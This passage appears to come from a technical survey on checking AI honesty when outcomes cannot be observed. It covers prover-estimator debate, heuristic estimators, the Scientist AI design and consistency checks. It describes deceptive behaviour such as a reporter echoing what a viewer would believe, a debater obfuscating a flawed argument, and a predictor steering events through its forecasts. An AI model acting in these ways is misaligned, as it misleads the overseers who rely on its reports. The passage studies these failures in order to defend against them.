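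Proper scoring rules don't solve the problem either, because eliciting latent knowledge requires a system that stays honest after training, when nobody scores its answers.

### Reading the code when there are no outcomes

At the highest level of access that Dwork and colleagues define, a test can read the predictor's code. This makes the tests stronger, but they still compare real outcomes with outcomes simulated from the predictions. Suppose an auditor reads the reporter's code and finds that it works by simulating a human viewer. This finding gives a test an advantage only if it helps the auditor pick out cases where the predictions disagree with the outcomes. The same is true of finding that a risk score changes with a defendant's race.

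The auditor could look for scenes in which the camera is probably showing a fake picture, but would then need records of where the diamond really was. If human labels replace those records, a simulator that predicts the labels perfectly passes every test, including tests that use its code. If a claim has neither an outcome nor a label, there is nothing to compare with the simulated outcomes, so the definition doesn't apply. The auditor may still find good evidence of dishonesty in the code, but that evidence concerns how the reporter produces its answers, which OI doesn't assess.

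## Extending the guarantee to claims that cannot be checked directly

When nobody can observe whether a claim is true, an auditor must compare the predictions with something else. Researchers have proposed several substitutes: a debate that ends in a question a person can settle, a mathematical argument, a Bayesian calculation from fixed data, and the system's own answers to related questions.

### A debate in which one side only estimates

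In AI debate, two AI systems argue about a question that is too hard for a human judge. They break it into smaller and smaller parts until they disagree about something the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) addresses the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can find the flaw.

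A standard test quickly shows two debaters that a certain number, the product of two very large primes, isn't prime. One of them claims that it is prime anyway, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and says that none of the intervals contains a factor. To win, the opponent has to point to the interval that does contain one. That means finding a factor, which is so hard for numbers like this that RSA encryption relies on the difficulty, so the opponent knows the argument has a flaw but can't locate it.

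In the new protocol, one system, Alice the prover, answers the question and breaks it into $q$ subclaims. The other, Bob the estimator, gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. Alice then picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right, and breaks that subclaim down further. This repeats until they reach a subclaim that the judge can settle.

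Let $\hat p$ be Bob's earlier probability for the claim under discussion, and let $a$ be 1 if Alice calls it too low, −1 if she calls it too high and 0 if she accepts it. A program draws truth values for the new subclaims from Bob's distribution and works out the answer $M$ that they imply for the claim. With $k$ rounds still to come, Alice's reward, which is also Bob's loss, is

$$r^k\,a\,(M-\hat p).$$

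In the last round, $k$ is 0 and the judge's answer replaces $M$. Because $r$ is below 1, later rounds count for more. If the debate breaks claims down $d$ times, Alice also receives $r^{d+1}$ at the start whenever a random draw from Bob's first estimate matches her answer.

For example, suppose Alice claims that the composite number is prime and splits the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten intervals. Exactly one interval contains a factor, but neither Alice nor Bob knows which. Bob reports this, so each subclaim of the form "this interval contains no factor" gets a probability of 0.9. For simplicity, assume the judge can determine whether the interval Alice picks contains a factor. If she says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. Her average gain is also zero if she says "too high". If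 she knew which interval contained the factor, she could gain 0.9 by saying "too high" for that interval, but then Bob could find the factor too by running the same search.

### Where outcome indistinguishability enters the proof

Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are true. He needs probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, which is outcome indistinguishability (OI) with Alice's computations as the test class. Alice's reward in each round is itself one of the tests. If no test of roughly her power has an advantage above $\delta$, her average reward per round is below $2\delta$. Setting $r=1/\rho$ and adding up the rounds gives the soundness result, which limits what any strategy can earn her:

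$$\text{Alice's average total}\ \le\ \frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta,\qquad \eta=(2d+1)\,\delta .$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a relative of the patching algorithm to prove that a suitable Bob exists. It makes $O(2^q/\delta^2)$ corrections. Nobody can run it on a hard question, because every correction uses the true answers. The proof shows only that a Bob of limited size exists, so training has to find one through the rewards of the game.

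### Correct arguments that fail

Bob can also use his ten probabilities of 0.9 against a correct argument. Suppose the number is prime, so all ten subclaims are true, but Bob still insists that exactly one is false. Each of his probabilities is only 0.1 too low, but together they imply that the number isn't prime. Alice can earn only 0.1 by pointing to any of them. An honest Bob would have given her $r^2$ at the start, which is 0.25 if $r$ is 1/2, so Bob does better by lying. If $r$ is 1/10, an honest Bob would have given her only 0.01, so he no longer gains by lying.

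The right value of $r$ therefore depends on how fragile the argument is. A step is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. For ten subclaims that all have to be true, $\rho$ is 10. Arguments that accumulate evidence are less fragile. If 8 of 12 studies support a drug, reversing 2 of them removes the majority. When the errors always fall on a random 2 of those 8, the answer for each of the 8 is wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion is always wrong, so $\rho$ is 4.

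If Alice can answer every subclaim that comes up and her argument is $\rho$-stable, an honest strategy earns her at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, however powerful Bob is. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability of error.

Bob needs a circuit of order $q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2$ gates, each of which may call Alice, where $n$ is the length of the question in bits. This size doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are, which defeats obfuscation, but the other factors can be enormous. For 12 subclaims, $q\,2^{3q}$ is about $8\times10^{11}$. With $\rho=4$ and three levels, guaranteeing that Alice is right 95% of the time requires an $\eta$ of about 0.00004, and $1/\eta^2$ then multiplies the size by 650 million. Splitting each claim into two parts that must both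 be true makes Bob much smaller, but then $\rho$ equals $q$ and the protocol loses its advantage over searching the whole argument. For stable arguments, that advantage can be large. With 12 subclaims and three levels, an opponent who challenged subclaims at random would need about 1,728 debates to find a single hidden flaw, while the new protocol gives a useful training signal after about 64.

The stability requirement is the main limitation. A long mathematical proof can fail because of one wrong step, so the protocol may reject a correct proof even when both sides know it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that this kind of error is safe, because a dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument. They suggest machine-checked proofs for mathematical steps and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's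 stability construction*, an online post that its author says no specialist has checked, objects that the earlier preprint obtained stability from a majority vote over independent evidence. The corrected definition requires stability however the errors are correlated, so it doesn't assume independence. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies the same measure of stability and proposes another protocol.

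Training also might not find the honest strategies. The theorem about correct answers concerns an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds almost as well as possible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language-model agents to play the game on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They call their work a study of "incentive misalignment", although they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

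Even a perfect equilibrium of the debate gives only the answers that follow from the judge's own verdicts on the smallest subclaims. For example, a judge who believes a faked camera picture will still believe it when the debate ends.

### Estimates from mathematical arguments

Some quantities would take far too long to compute exactly. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a hypothetical program that would estimate such a quantity from whatever arguments it is given, much as a proof checker evaluates a proof that someone else wrote. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no arguments, each digit should count as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back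 to 90. With proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate equals the exact sum, 78.

Arguments replace outcomes here, so we need a way to judge an estimate before all the arguments are in. Christiano and colleagues propose that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it expected the next proof to move its estimate from 90 to 92, it should say 92 already. Let $\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi)$ be the estimate of $Y$ from a set of arguments $\Pi$, and let $\Pi'$ be a smaller set within it. Then

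$$\mathbb{G}\bigl(\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi)\mid\Pi'\bigr)=\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi').$$

This condition compares the estimator only with itself, which creates a loophole. When asked to estimate one of its own future estimates, the estimator can detect this special case and repeat its current estimate, which satisfies the equation however bad its estimates are. The condition is also hard to work with, because it requires reasoning about how a complicated program estimates its own output.

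They therefore turn to a condition that compares estimates with true values. Choose a distribution of expressions $Y$ and a feature $X$ of each one. An estimator $f$ is accurate for $X$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f(Y))\,X\bigr]=0 .$$

This has the same form as multiaccuracy, with the value of the expression as the outcome and $X$ in place of group membership. For example, let $Y$ be the sixth decimal digit of the square root of a random whole number from 1 to 10,000. An estimate of 4.5 for every number is nearly right on average, but it is too high for the 100 perfect squares, whose sixth digit is 0. If $X$ is 1 for perfect squares and 0 otherwise, the expectation is 0.01 × (0 − 4.5) = −0.045. The familiar patch corrects this by lowering the estimate to 0 for perfect squares.

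The change closes the loophole but brings back the limits of multiaccuracy, because the guarantee holds only on average over a chosen distribution and only for the chosen features. Meeting it can also take a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues consider the average product of several correlated, normally distributed quantities. They prove that finding an accurate estimator that is a weighted sum of simple features is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. They conjecture that other accurate estimators for this problem are also infeasible. Approximate accuracy is feasible under certain assumptions about the features, and they leave the general case open.

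A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where most of these authors worked, has described a later project that grew out of this idea. The project aims to analyse a neural network's weights to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic, without waiting for an example. Its central rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen.

An example from number theory shows the rule's effect. Each whole number up to $2^{30}$, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 1,000 random numbers have a total score of 30, ordinary sampling gives 30/1,000 = 0.03. The new kind of estimator uses the presumption that the unchecked numbers average zero, and gives $30/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000003. If the scores behave like independent coin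 tosses, the true average is typically about 0.00003 in size, so the second estimate is far closer. Nobody has proved that they behave this way. ARC holds that if such a presumption fails, some further argument will explain why and can be used to correct the estimate.

So far, the researchers can beat sampling for simple networks, on average over random weights. Trained networks aren't random, and the group admits in its post that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of feeding a network's structure into an estimator. A network could also be scrambled so that no efficient analysis can learn anything from it beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC's answer is to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

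### A predictor with no stake in its answers

Most claims in ordinary text come with neither a proof nor an answer key. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called Scientist AI, whose training data separate what people said from what is true. Direct measurements, computation results and proven statements enter the data as facts. The claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards enters only as a record that the Flat Earth Society made it in 2025. The truth of that claim is unobserved, so the predictor has to estimate its probability from how well it helps to explain all the records.

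The target is the Bayesian posterior

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n),$$

where $P_0$ is a broad set of initial probabilities over causal models of the world and $D_n$ is a fixed collection of $n$ records. This posterior takes the place of the observed outcome. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates the posterior and its answers don't depend on what they would bring about. An honest predictor in this sense can still be wrong if the data are poor.

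Their case for the design consists of two arguments, which they call semi-formal because proofs in them rest partly on informal assumptions. The argument for accuracy assumes that:

- some causal model in the collection is correct, and the data become informative enough to reveal what observations can reveal about it;
- the posterior is the only minimum of the training objective;
- facts about the world explain the records better than a separate account of each speaker's words;
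- the predictor learns what statements mean, including kinds that rarely appear as facts in the data;
- with enough computing power, the predictor gets close to the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask.

Unjustified confidence therefore becomes rare. For example, questions that the predictor scores above 0.95 while the posterior is below 0.9 become a vanishing share of the total. This follows almost directly from the last assumption, because the two numbers differ by more than 0.05 on those questions and the assumption makes such differences rare.

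The argument extends to claims without outcomes. Nobody can observe whether a drug saved Ana's life, but "the posterior probability that it did is below 0.4" is a mathematical statement, and the data and the initial probabilities determine whether it is true. However, the predictor approaches the posterior, not the fact. In the drug trial described earlier, any share of patients from 20% to 50% fits the data. Two reasonable choices of $P_0$ might lead to answers of 0.25 and 0.45, and no amount of further trial data would show which is better.

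The safety argument is about predictors that might steer events through their answers, like the regulator who understates the risk of bank failures. Scientist AI's training never rewards an answer for its effects. The predictor learns to forecast the consequences of publishing each number, but the actual consequences never feed back into the same training run. If several forecasts would each come true once published, separate software chooses among them by explicit, audited rules.

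Bengio and colleagues express this indifference as a symmetry. If we swap futures that are equally likely under the initial probabilities, training should treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In one of their examples, published forecasts push a number left or right along a line. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number to +5 from both sides. The symmetry doesn't rule out all steering, though, because the predictor could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image.

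The safety theorem covers a predictor behind a guardrail, which withholds any answer that the predictor itself rates as raising the odds of a specified harm too much. A predictor is dangerous if deploying it would still raise those odds beyond a set limit. At every step of training,

$$\Pr[\text{the predictor is dangerous}]\ \le\ C\cdot R .$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and training can multiply that share by at most $C$. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million. If $C$ is a billion, the bound is 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

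Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make them all. But one learned habit, such as underrating the harm in friendly-sounding replies, could produce all 10,000 mistakes together. They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but without that assumption they have no estimate of $R$. They say that neither $R$ nor $C$ can be computed directly in practice, and that experiments could refute a claim that $R$ is small but could not establish it on their own.

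Another objection is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since the predictor might learn to report what people would conclude instead of what it has worked out. As a partial answer, a component called the Explainer must state the unobserved claims behind a prediction in words, and the predictor gives each claim a probability that people can inspect. Whenever someone is recorded as asserting a claim, the Explainer must include the proposition that the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues concede that knowledge the model can't put into words could escape this check, but argue that a hidden process would still need the coordinated mistakes that the theorem makes unlikely. They also leave an important part of the design unfinished, because they specify what the program that sorts the records must achieve but not how it would work.

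### Checking answers against each other

Prover-estimator debate rewards Alice for finding inconsistencies between Bob's answers in successive rounds. A simpler method looks for inconsistencies in one system's answers, and needs neither an opponent nor a judge. It checks the answers against the laws of probability instead of against the outcome. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed such consistency checks in 2023, and Paleka and colleagues applied them to forecasting in 2024.

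Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.6 that someone will walk on Mars by 2050 and, asked separately, 0.5 that nobody will. The two should add up to 1, so we already know that at least one of them is off by 0.05 or more. Someone who bought both bets at these prices, where the winning bet pays 1, would pay 1.10 and lose 0.10 whatever happened.

We can improve the forecasts without knowing the outcome. Lowering both by 0.05 gives 0.55 and 0.45. If someone walks on Mars, the sum of the squared errors falls from 0.41 to 0.405. If nobody does, it falls from 0.61 to 0.605.

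Other checks link more than two answers. Suppose a system gives event $B$ a probability of 0.5, and gives $A$ a probability of 0.8 if $B$ happens and 0.4 if it doesn't. These answers imply a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 for $A$. If the system instead gives $A$ a probability of 0.3, at least one of the four answers is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

Passing the checks is much weaker evidence of truthfulness than failing them is of error, because a falsehood can be consistent. When the diamond has been stolen but its picture still appears on the camera, a reporter that says what a viewer would believe gives probability 1 to "the diamond is in the room", 0 to "someone stole it" and 0 to "the camera is showing a fake picture". These answers obey every law of probability. Ten yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 combinations of answers. A system that is certain of any one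 combination passes every check, but only one combination is true.

One reply is to tie the uncheckable claims to checkable ones. Suppose a system estimates whether companies meant to mislead a regulator, which nobody can observe, and whether they deleted their emails, which investigators can. It estimates that 90% of the companies that meant to mislead deleted their emails, and 20% of the others did. Investigators find that 30% of all the companies deleted their emails. The share that meant to mislead must then be (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or about 14%, so a system that puts it at 50% fails the check. But the system would pass with the same 50% if it changed the 90% to 40%, since 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 is also 0.3. To show that 40% is wrong, someone would have to know which companies meant to mislead.
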